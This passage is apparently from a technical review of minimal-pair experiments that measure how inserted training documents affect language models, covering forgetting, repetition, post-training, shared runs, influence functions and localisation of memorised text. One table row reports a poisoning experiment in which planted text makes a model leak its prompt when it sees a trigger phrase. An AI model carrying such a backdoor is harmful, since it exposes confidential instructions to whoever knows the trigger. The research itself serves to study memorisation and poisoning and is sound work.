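The loss was so small because a new data order accounts for only about 12% of the noise. On unseen text, the two control runs differed with a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per document. Both documents of a pair carry this noise, so it contributes about 2 × 0.0075², or 0.00011, to the variance of their difference. The total variance is 0.0309², or 0.00095, and most of the rest comes from how differently individual documents respond to the insertion.

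The exact data order hardly mattered for estimating an average effect over thousands of documents or for testing a collection, which challenges the need for strict matching. With a threshold for each source, however, the matched control detected about twice as many documents. Those detection rates depend on a few extreme scores and are less stable than the other results, but they fit the expectation that matching helps most when researchers need a precise score for a single document.

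Both controls went through the same 4 trillion tokens of pretraining before their data orders diverged, so we can't tell from this result what happens when the initial weights differ. The second control also used exactly the official data mixture, so a reference that an outsider trained from a published description would probably be weaker.

The 92% is no evidence about how the models' internal components compare, because it comes only from the probabilities that the models gave to text. Models can agree closely on those probabilities without sharing an internal layout, as the differently seeded controls of Speck and Shepard did.

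The OLMo 2 controls may well share a neuron layout, since Frankle and colleagues found that networks copied late enough in training stayed connected even when the copies were trained on different data orders. But Banaei and colleagues didn't compare weights or activations. Subtracting one model's neurons from the other's would require either checking that the neurons align or using the control with the same data order.

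The starting checkpoint did worst because it lacks everything else the treated model learned from the 50 billion tokens, and that learning affected some documents more than others.

### Why the finished model hides forgetting

Documents inserted early left about as strong a trace in the finished OLMo 2 model as documents inserted late. Over the first 90% of the run, the effect rose by only 0.00036 nats for each 1,000-update delay in insertion. We might conclude from the finished model alone that it forgot nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

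Results from intermediate checkpoints indicate that the difference comes from the inserted document rather than its subject matter. Banaei and colleagues scored every document on the treated model and its control every 1,000 updates. Before a document was inserted, its effect was within 0.0011 nats of zero, as expected. The effect jumped at the first checkpoint after the insertion, then decayed. On average, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

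The decay is not visible in the final model because the learning rate falls steadily to zero over this stage. An early document changes the weights more, but its effect has more time to fade. The effect of documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates peaked at 0.0843 nats and fell to 21% of that, while the effect of documents inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217 nats and fell to 82%. Both groups ended at about 0.018 nats.

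The true peaks were probably higher, since the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after an insertion. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how much the model retained.

We have no reason to expect the two effects to cancel under another schedule, and Banaei and colleagues warn against assuming they will. In *Hubble*, late insertions left a much stronger trace than early ones, perhaps because its learning rate didn't fall to zero. But the two experiments also differ in how often they repeated texts and how long training lasted.

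### Repeated copies

Banaei and colleagues inserted 2 to 32 copies of some arXiv papers. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The third column below shows the effect per copy.

| Copies | Effect in nats per token | Effect per copy | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 | 41% |
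| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 | not given |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 | 100% |

With 32 copies, each token became about twice as probable on average. Most papers became detectable somewhere between four and eight copies, but the detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 copies, and 40 at 32. With so few pairs, a single high-scoring unseen paper could set the threshold.

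The spacing of the copies made little difference to the average effect. When the researchers put all four copies of each of 60 papers within 1% of the run, the effect was 0.0757 nats, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole run. If there were a learnability threshold like the one Chang and colleagues inferred, we would expect spacing to matter more. But they measured whether a model can state a fact, and a gain in likelihood doesn't require that.

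Repetition also helped detection in models trained from scratch. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights for either one pass over a dataset or two passes over half of it, keeping the total amount of training the same. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two.

### What is left after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by further training, which might erase the small trace of a document seen once. Banaei and colleagues put the treated model and its control through the institute's recipe for OLMo 2 1B, with the same data, order and seeds for both. The first stage trains on example answers, the second on preferences between pairs of answers, and the last uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems.

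The effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 nats after the first stage and recovered to 0.0199 after the second. At the point that matches the institute's released assistant, it was 0.0196 nats, 89% of the original effect. The AUC fell further, from 0.767 to 0.697, because the variation between documents grew.

Documents that stood out in the pretrained model also often no longer did so in the assistant. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. The detection AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts, which had been the easiest to detect, and rose slightly for full arXiv papers, from 0.718 to 0.737.

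All these measurements come from one model with 1 billion parameters and one 50-billion-token stage of its training. Banaei and colleagues don't know whether larger models or longer runs would behave the same way.

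## What can replace a second full training run?

A strict minimal pair takes two full training runs, unless a released model can serve as the control. Researchers can use less compute by putting many experiments into one run, branching two short runs from a checkpoint, training many small models on random subsets of a corpus, comparing texts that one model trained on at different times, or estimating a text's effect from a finished model's gradients. Each of these options relies on an assumption that a matched pair doesn't need.

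### Many experiments in one run

Ten research groups with ten different insertions could share one treated model that contains all ten, instead of training ten models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments in the same run. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken almost 29,000. They also trained treated models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

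For the 1B model, the control was the Allen Institute's own run, which had the same initial weights and batches. That run continued for trillions more tokens, so its learning rate was still high at step 90,000. To get a comparable finished model, Bordt and Pawelczyk took the checkpoint from that step and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 10,000 steps, as they had for the treated model. The ten experiments barely affected overall ability. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the control answered 55.51% correctly and the treated model 55.15%.

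Five of the experiments repeated earlier work, and in each case the main finding held up.

| Experiment | Earlier finding | Result in the shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | The unfair advantage grows with the number of copies and fades with further training | About 1 percentage point with 4 copies, 19 points with 144 |
| Planted secrets | Models memorise rare tokens more easily than random or model-generated ones | Same ranking |
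| Verbatim completion | A model can complete a text that it never saw word for word | 74.4% of the tested sequences completed |
| Poisoning | Planted training text can make a model repeat its prompt when it sees a trigger phrase | The trigger significantly increased the share of prompts leaked |
| Forgetting | Loss on a batch drops sharply after training on it, then mostly recovers | Same pattern |

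Bordt and Pawelczyk call these conceptual replications because their model, corpus and length of training differ from the originals. We can compare the direction of each effect with the earlier work, but not its exact size. If one experiment had weakened another's effect by a third, these replications probably wouldn't have revealed it.

### Testing whether the experiments interact

A shared run gives the right answer for each experiment only if the others don't change its result. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this formally. Let Yᵢ be the outcome of experiment i, and let the superscript list the experiments in the run. The experiments are independent if

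Yᵢ^{i} and Yᵢ^{i and T} have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the other experiments. Testing every combination of ten experiments would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, full runs.

They approximate this with a much cheaper procedure, continual pretraining dependence testing:

1. Load a partly trained checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B.
2. Train it for 100 steps, with one experiment's data replacing about 1% of the normal data.
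3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data is absent.
4. Repeat this for each experiment, then once more with all the data together.

The results form a matrix. Its diagonal shows how each experiment affects its own outcome, and the other entries show how it affects the other experiments' outcomes. Each short run uses about 210 million tokens, so the whole test takes around 1% of the main run's compute.

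To estimate the noise, they trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without insertions and recorded how much the scores fluctuated. They treat an effect as significant if it is larger than the full range of those fluctuations. They say the resulting interval is a valid 95% confidence interval if the 20 recorded scores are independent. Independence seems doubtful, since neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training, but the range is still useful for judging the size of an effect.

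Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the test on ten standard benchmarks, where they expected interactions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the test can detect a real interaction. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, either in the 1B model or in the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models.

The test couldn't cover the verbatim-completion experiment, which depends on certain texts being absent throughout training. Leaving them out for 100 steps does little to a model that has already trained on them. The test could also miss interactions that build up over tens of thousands of steps. The separate single-area models that Wei and colleagues trained are better evidence about those interactions, though training them took three more full runs.

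In one experiment, a program measured every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned some invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts would appear in later data. If another experiment had slowed the learning of these facts, the program would have added copies to compensate, and the interaction between the two experiments might not have shown up in the final score.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments in one training run only if they target unrelated behaviours and change little of the corpus.

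### Branching from a checkpoint

The short runs in the dependence test are an example of branching from a checkpoint, as Banaei and colleagues did for their OLMo 2 pair. A branch can be just 100 steps long, which for OLMo 2 1B uses 0.1% as many tokens as the 210-billion-token run.

The added assumption is that a short-term effect on a partly trained model is evidence about the effect researchers care about, usually the one in the finished model. How well this assumption holds depends partly on the optimizer and the learning rate.

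A branch that ends immediately after the insertion would miss most of the inserted text's effect. Most language models train with Adam or a close variant, which updates each weight using two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. With a common setting, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and takes 10% from the new gradient. The inserted text therefore has only 10% of its direct effect at the step where it appears, another 9% at the next step, and about 93% in total after 25 steps. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted whole batches, the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, and they suspect that this averaging is the reason.

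Both branches should also start with Adam's saved averages as well as the saved weights. If the averages start from zero, Adam's standard correction makes the first update move nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. This disturbs both branches similarly, but the researchers would then be measuring how the text affects a model that has just been disturbed. A new warmup would reduce the disturbance, but it would also change the learning rate at which the model trains on the inserted text.

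Bordt and Pawelczyk restored the saved averages and used no warmup. In their 100-step branches, replacing 0.001% of the data (about 2,100 tokens) generally had no measurable effect on test scores. Replacing 0.1% with maths problems raised accuracy on the easiest problems by 20 percentage points, and replacing 5% slightly worsened the loss on ordinary text. Speck and Shepard could detect the effect of a single passage because they measured likelihoods, which are more sensitive than test scores.

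A high learning rate makes the immediate effect of a text larger but also lets later updates overwrite more of it, as in Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 run. A short branch from that run would have measured only the peak effects. To find out what remains in a finished model, researchers need to continue both branches until the learning rate has fallen to its final value, which takes more compute.

Short branches seem more reliable for comparing effects than for measuring their final size. When Bordt and Pawelczyk kept the insertion fixed and lengthened the test from 50 steps to 500, the measured effects shrank, but the pattern of interactions between benchmarks stayed the same.

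### Many models on random subsets

Counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang and colleagues estimated with their 400 small models, builds on an idea that Feldman and Zhang used for image classifiers in 2020. For models f₁, …, f_m trained on random subsets S₁, …, S_m, let M(fᵢ, x) be the share of tokens in document x that model i predicts correctly. The score of document x is

mem(x) = mean of M(fᵢ, x) over models with x in Sᵢ − mean of M(fᵢ, x) over models without x in Sᵢ

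Here is an invented example with four models and two documents.

| Model | Trained on A? | Accuracy on A | Trained on B? | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | No | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.86 | Yes | 0.84 |
| 3 | No | 0.30 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 4 | No | 0.26 | No | 0.78 |

For A, the score is 0.88 − 0.28 = 0.60, so how well the models predict it depends heavily on having trained on it. For B, the score is 0.83 − 0.79 = 0.04, because even the models that never saw B can predict most of it. The method needs no extra runs for B because it regroups the same four models.

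A low score can mean that a document is easy or that it is too hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

The same models can also show how document x affects predictions of another document, y. Researchers still group the models by x but measure accuracy on y. This isolates one document's effect on another, which a minimal pair with thousands of insertions can't do.

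The method relies on random differences between the models averaging out. With 400 models, the standard error of a score is about 12% of the standard deviation between models. Predicting the result of training on any chosen subset takes far more runs. Zhang and colleagues cite a project that needed 300,000 models for CIFAR-10 alone.

Even a precise score is an average over many training runs. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that it measures what an architecture tends to memorise rather than what a specific model has memorised. Averaging over data orders also hides the effect of when a model trained on a document. Zhang and colleagues' models went through their data 60 times, so their scores may not apply to models that see most documents only once.

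### Data order as a natural experiment

Lesci and colleagues avoid training any models by using the random order in which an existing model trained on its data. By step 50,000 of a single pass, the model has trained on the texts in batch 40,000 but not on the held-out validation set. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of memorisation, but the estimate is wrong if one group is easier to predict.

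To correct for this, Lesci and colleagues use difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They measure how much the model's average log-likelihood changes on each group between two checkpoints, one just before the batch and one after it. If the model trains on the batch at step g, and Y is the average log-likelihood at a checkpoint, the effect at checkpoint c is

effect = [Y_c(batch) − Y_{g−1}(batch)] − [Y_c(validation) − Y_{g−1}(validation)]

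Suppose the batch improves from −2.600 to −2.540 nats per token, while the validation set improves from −2.610 to −2.570. The gains are 0.060 and 0.040, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.020. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.030, because the batch was slightly easier from the start.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that if the model had not trained on the batch, its average performance on those texts would have changed by the same amount as its performance on the validation set. The two groups of texts don't need to be equally difficult. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

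The parallel trends assumption could fail if copies of the batch's texts appear elsewhere in the training data, because the copies would improve the batch's score but not the validation score. Lesci and colleagues used models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile to reduce this risk. Researchers can check whether the two scores moved together before the model trained on the batch, but they can't observe how the scores would have moved afterwards without that training.

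Subtracting the validation set's gain also removes the effect of general learning, including spillover that benefits both groups equally. The result is therefore closer to Banaei and colleagues' comparison with held-out partners than to a simple difference between two models' scores.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so they had to treat all the texts in each interval as if the model had trained on them at once. The immediate effect tended to be strongest when the learning rate was high. By the end of the first pass over the data, many batches no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the strongest. Larger models retained more, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation.

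The patterns were similar enough across model sizes that those in a 410-million-parameter model could help predict those in the 12-billion-parameter one. Like Wei and colleagues, Lesci and colleagues recommend putting text that a model shouldn't memorise early in training. Their method gives only averages for groups of texts, so it can't show whether the model memorised a particular document.

### Influence functions

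An influence function estimates how removing one training example would change a model, without any retraining. For a model trained on N examples, the predicted change in the loss on text y after removing example x is

change in loss on y ≈ (1/N) ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The gradients ∇L(x) and ∇L(y) show how the losses on x and y respond to small changes in the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights. A positive result means removing x would make the model worse at predicting y.

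Suppose a model with one weight fits ten numbers by minimising the average squared error, so the best weight is their mean, 5. One of the numbers is 14. The influence function predicts that removing it would move the weight to 5 + (5 − 14)/10 = 4.1, while refitting gives exactly 4.0. The estimate is close because the loss has a single minimum and the model has reached it. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

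In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the predictions with real leave-one-out retraining, in which they deleted one example and trained again. They did this for 20 examples per network. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the finished weights | Proximal response |
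|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation below about 0.44 in size isn't distinguishable from zero, so the first two columns give little evidence of any useful relationship.

Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to five sources. First, influence functions describe a small change around the finished weights, while retraining starts from the beginning. Second, in practice they include a damping term, which keeps the weights close to their current values. Third, they assume that training has converged, but retraining may change a model simply by training it for longer. The other two sources, the linear approximation and errors in solving the equations, were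 much smaller than the first three for most networks.

The last column of the table shows the proximal Bregman response function, which influence functions approximate well. To compute it, researchers start from the finished model and raise its loss on one example, while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate this response and not, as most people had thought, the effect of retraining without the example. For a minimal pair, however, the effect of retraining is what matters, because the control model is trained without the text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the same reinterpretation to much larger language models.

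### Checking attribution scores against retraining

Influence functions are one kind of data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour. Recent work tests these scores by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each entity and retrained. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods, rather than simpler baselines, had chosen which examples to remove.

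*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution methods often miss the relevant document because they average scores over all its tokens, when only a few contain the evidence. On a test with invented facts, using only the highest token scores raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a second test, changing the loss used to compute the gradients improved results in actual retraining by up to 4.9 times.

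These tests show that the scores can find influential examples, but not that they predict the size of each effect. *LoRIF* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the linear datamodelling score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual results across models retrained on different subsets of the data. For GPT-2 small with 233,000 training examples, one of the more accurate configurations scored 0.39 and required about 2,300 GiB of stored gradients. A version compressed to 4.1 GiB scored 0.14.

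Retraining the largest models takes too much compute, so researchers often use a tail-patch test instead. They train the finished model for one more step on the examples that an attribution method scores highest, in effect creating a one-step branch, and check how much its prediction of the target text changes. On GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* found that gradient-based methods with better datamodelling scores also did better on the tail-patch test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that full retraining supported its tail-patch results. This agreement may not hold for models too large to retrain.

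Retraining is itself a noisy reference because the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting how the distribution of possible models depends on the data. They also show that influence functions can arise from this approach without the usual assumption of a single minimum. Their work suggests checking attribution scores against averages over several retrained models instead of a single one.

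Scores computed only from the finished model don't account for when it trained on an example, so they can't distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning (*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, 2024). Saved checkpoints help, but estimates based on them are still imperfect. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* estimates how much each example moves a model towards its final weights. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the correlation between the checkpoint-based estimate and the exact calculation was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 later on and 0.95 near the end. Even the exact calculation leaves out the running averages used by the Adam optimizer.

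On this evidence, attribution scores are most useful for choosing which texts to study. Researchers can then measure the effects of those texts with a branch or a full pair.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Cost | Added assumption | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many experiments in one run | One full treated run, plus a control if no released one fits | The experiments don't affect one another | What do several small, unrelated insertions do to a finished model? |
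| Branching from a checkpoint | Two continuations, which can be very short | The effect during the continuation represents the effect of interest | How does a model at this stage respond to this text? |
| Random subsets | Hundreds of small training runs | Other differences average out, and small models are informative about the one of interest | Which documents does this kind of model tend to memorise? |
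| Difference-in-differences | No training, but many texts to score at saved checkpoints | Parallel trends | How much does this model retain from each stage of training? |
| Influence functions | No retraining, but gradients for every candidate example | A local approximation around the finished model ranks examples usefully | Which training examples should researchers test next? |

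## Can interpretability methods find where inserted text is stored?

Existing methods can locate inserted text to some extent. They find neurons that a model needs to reproduce a memorised text, but the same neurons often help with other texts too. A minimal pair shows which text the treated model learned but not which weights store it, so researchers can't check a method's output against a known location.

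### The ablation test

Localisation methods select the layers, neurons or weights that a piece of learned text seems to depend on. Researchers usually check this by switching those parts off (ablation), for example by setting the neurons' activations to zero. If the selection was right, the model trained with the inserted text should lose that text and keep everything else.

The control model's loss on the inserted text shows how high the treated model's loss should rise if ablation removes what it learned from that text. In an invented example, the treated model's loss on an inserted biography is 0.5 nats per token and the control's is 3.0. If ablation raises the treated model's loss to 2.5, it has closed 2.0 nats of the 2.5-nat gap, or 80%. If the loss rises to 6.0, the ablation has damaged the model's general ability, because the control never trained on the biography and its loss is only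 3.0.

Successful ablation doesn't prove that the selected neurons store the text, because they may only pass the information along. Researchers also can't settle the question by treating another localisation method's answer as correct. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) points out that this is circular, because it measures only whether the two methods agree.

### Writing a text into chosen weights

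One way to test these methods against a known answer is to decide in advance where the text will be stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in the injection benchmark of *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, which multiplies each neuron's vector of output weights by that neuron's activation and adds up the results.

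They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the release of the models' training data, and made a separate copy of the model for each sentence. In each copy, they randomly picked 0.1% or 1% of the vectors, froze the rest of the model, and fine-tuned the chosen vectors on the sentence until its loss fell below 0.05. They then tested whether a localisation method could find the neurons whose vectors they had fine-tuned.

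The deletion benchmark uses text that models memorised during ordinary pretraining, so the neurons that store it are not known. The benchmark ablates the neurons that each method selects for one memorised sequence, then measures how many tokens the model still predicts correctly in that sequence and in the others it memorised.

They compared five methods:

- Activations ranks neurons by how active they are on the text.
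- Integrated gradients estimates how much the prediction changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value.
- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures the damage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from network pruning, search for a small set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the text when most others are suppressed.

The table gives the results for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in a layer, and the injection had used 0.1%. The figure for random selection in the first results column is the expected value.

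| Method | Injected neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target sequence | Accuracy lost on other memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Activations | 52.5% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-Out | 26.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

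All five methods did far better than random selection, but none was precise. Hard Concrete found most of the injected neurons partly because it could select five times as many neurons as had been injected, so only about 17% of its selections were correct. When it could select only as many as had been injected, it found 48.5% of them.

Chang, Thomason and Jia report that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently. On this model, the two pruning methods scored highest on both, but Activations did better than integrated gradients at finding injected neurons and worse at deletion.

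In GPT-2 XL, ablating the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also made the model worse at reproducing other addresses. Similar confusion occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. The deletion benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

The memory also seemed to be spread over many layers. Ablating about 300 neurons chosen by integrated gradients across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased more of the target than ablating the same number in a single layer. The one exception was a layer near the input, where ablation also badly damaged the other sequences.

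These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are GPT-2 and Pythia and the methods date from 2023 or earlier. Even with newer models, the injection benchmark would still test whether a method can find an artificial storage location, because the researchers chose it at random. Pretraining might store the same sentence quite differently. The model also may not use all the fine-tuned vectors, so some of the neurons a method misses may not matter.

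### Later tests with a known location

Other researchers have tried to control where a model stores text during training. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tied each training example to its own subset of neurons and found that this could confine memorisation to those neurons. The confinement weakened as the network had more neurons shared between examples. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) also isolates memorisation during training, and it reuses Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to search for memorised text after training.

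*LACUNA* is the closest successor to the injection benchmark. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights. The models learned the details while continuing to learn language, which is closer to real pretraining than fine-tuning a few vectors on one sentence.

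They used these models to test unlearning methods, with three of the six groups as the forget set. To measure whether each method mainly changed the weights that stored those groups' details, they used the AUC. Here, that is the chance that a randomly chosen storage weight shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen weight from the rest of the model. On email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A method that was given the storage locations scored 0.915. Yet the model's outputs suggested that SimNPO had made it forget the addresses almost as well as the informed method had.

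The 0.515 is probably generous, because the researchers scored each method's edits in several ways and kept the best result. But the score doesn't show that Hard Concrete would fail too. *LACUNA* measures where unlearning methods make their changes, whereas the localisation methods from the older benchmark select whole neurons. The storage weights are scattered at random, so every neuron contains roughly the same share of them, and no choice of whole neurons could score much above chance.

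Changing the right weights may make unlearning harder to reverse, at least for some kinds of data. After further fine-tuning on other personal data, the informed method leaked fewer of the forgotten email addresses than the other methods, but SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the informed method on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

### Where ordinary training puts a text

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training from Pythia checkpoints with and without inserted passages, then looked for signs of how the model trained on the passages had stored them. They did not choose where the passages would be stored. They used 100 passages of internet text published after the Pile was collected, each 256 tokens long, and also made shuffled versions with the same tokens in random order.

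After training on one copy of a passage, with batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage on average, and about 5 of a shuffled one. With repeated copies, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones, and models usually memorised natural text better than shuffled text. Both results suggest that memorisation uses what a model has already learned about language. If so, there may be no self-contained store of the passage for an interpretability method to find.

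Huang and colleagues gave the treated model the start of a memorised passage and let it continue. They replaced the internal state for one token of that prompt, at one layer, with a state from unrelated text. If this changed the next memorised token, the model's prediction of that token depended on the replaced state.

Many tokens in the continuation did not depend on the prompt in this way, and the share that depended on it fell as the continuation went on. Some tokens depended on grammar instead, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model may memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the rest using its general language ability.

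This is good evidence that no single state in the prompt contains the whole passage, but weaker evidence about where the weights store it. A model could store a passage as a chain in which every few tokens prompt the next few. Later tokens would then depend less on the original prompt, even if the weights that store the chain were all in one place.

The control model more directly supports the idea that general ability accounts for some of the correct predictions. It correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the memorised passages without having trained on those passages. These tokens shouldn't count for or against a localisation method, and we couldn't identify them without a control.

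Huang and colleagues also showed that a model can retain a text that seems to have been removed. They took 50-token continuations that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised, applied three removal methods, and tried about 1,000 altered versions of each prompt. After neuron pruning, the original prompt produced an average of 4 matching tokens. The best altered prompt produced 14 when they lengthened or shortened the prompt and 11 when they replaced words with similar ones. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the text less likely, the figures were 19, 35 and 31. Some of the increase comes from taking the best result out of many attempts, but testing an ablation with only the original prompt can overstate how much of the text the ablation removed.

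### Patching between the two models

Ablation tests whether the treated model needs certain parts to produce the inserted text. With a minimal pair, researchers can also test whether an internal state from the treated model is enough to make the control produce that text. They run both models on the same prompt, copy a hidden state (the vector that a layer passes on for one token) from the treated model into the control, and let the control's remaining layers finish the computation. If the control then produces inserted text that it couldn't produce before, the copied state must have carried the missing information.

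Copying a vector from one model into the other works only if both models use the same coordinates, so the two models need to start from the same weights. Otherwise the patch would fail even if the vector contained the whole answer, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the information was stored elsewhere. A learned mapping between the two coordinate systems might help, but it could also learn some of the inserted text.

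Huang and colleagues copied internal states between branches of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They tested about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, leaving out tokens that the control could already predict. When they copied the final layer's states into the control, it produced the right next token 85% of the time. This mainly checks that the two branches' coordinates match, because only the output step remains after the final layer. The result suggests that the match was good but imperfect.

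Patching rarely produced more than a couple of memorised tokens in a row, and the success rate was almost zero by four tokens. For patches at the final layer, this partly follows from the model's design, because later tokens don't attend to those states. The same result at earlier layers shows that the copied states didn't contain enough information for the control to continue the passage.

They also used patching to ask which components differ between the models. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the comparison was

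R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p_out is the success rate after copying the component's output from the treated model, and p_in is the rate after copying only its input, so that the control's own component computes the output. The baseline, p_none, is the rate without copying either. If the three rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be 0.6, meaning that copying only the input gave 60% of the improvement that copying the output did, even though the control's component had not trained on the passage.

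R was above 50% for most feed-forward and attention components. It was around 30% for the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, which makes them the most likely places for passage-specific storage. But even there, the control's component accounted for nearly a third of the effect. This suggests that the memory is spread unevenly across layers and mixed with general computation.

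### A worked example: grafting in TULIP

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) used patching to find the depth at which a model has computed its answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, the set of questions and answers about invented authors. The treated model trained on the full set, and the control (which they call the oracle) trained on all but a 5% forget set.

One question asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date. The treated model answers "Hina Ameen", which is correct in this invented world, while the control makes up "Anaya Jehangir". To test a particular layer, the researchers would proceed as follows:

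1. Run the treated model on the question and the correct answer up to the token being tested, and save the layer's hidden state at the last position.
2. Run the control on the same text, and replace its hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the control's remaining layers finish, and check whether its top prediction is the correct token.
4. Repeat at every layer and for every token of the answer.

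On its own, the control predicted 61% of the forget-set tokens correctly without having trained on the answers, because it was given the correct earlier tokens each time and much of an answer is ordinary phrasing. With the grafted state, it predicted all of them. The other 39% are the tokens for which it needed information from the treated model.

The 100% alone says little about location, since a graft at the last layer should nearly always work. The useful measurement is how early the graft starts to work. For each input x, Kim and colleagues define a boundary

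ℓ*(x) = the earliest layer ℓ such that grafting at ℓ, and at every later layer, gives the correct token

The treated model forms the answer in the layers up to the boundary. The layers after it only turn the resulting state into an output, which the control model's later layers can also do. The boundary varied widely between inputs, so no single layer was the right place to look for every answer.

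The boundary shows the layer at which the information is complete, which can be later than the layer whose weights store it. For example, a fact could enter the hidden state of an earlier token at layer 5 and reach the last token through attention at layer 15. A graft at the last token would then begin to work only at layer 15, even though the fact was stored near layer 5. Grafting at earlier tokens as well would help distinguish where the fact is stored from where attention moves it.

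Kim and colleagues found that their unlearning method worked best when they applied it at each input's estimated boundary, and less well at earlier or later layers. This supports intervening at the boundary, but it doesn't confirm that the facts are stored there, because earlier research cited by both *LACUNA* and Chang, Thomason and Jia found that successful editing is a poor guide to whether localisation was correct.

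### Placebo tests

A localisation method will always select some neurons, even for text the model never learned. Researchers therefore need placebo tests on such text, where a method that finds only inserted text should find nothing.

| Placebo | Procedure | Expected result if the localisation is specific |
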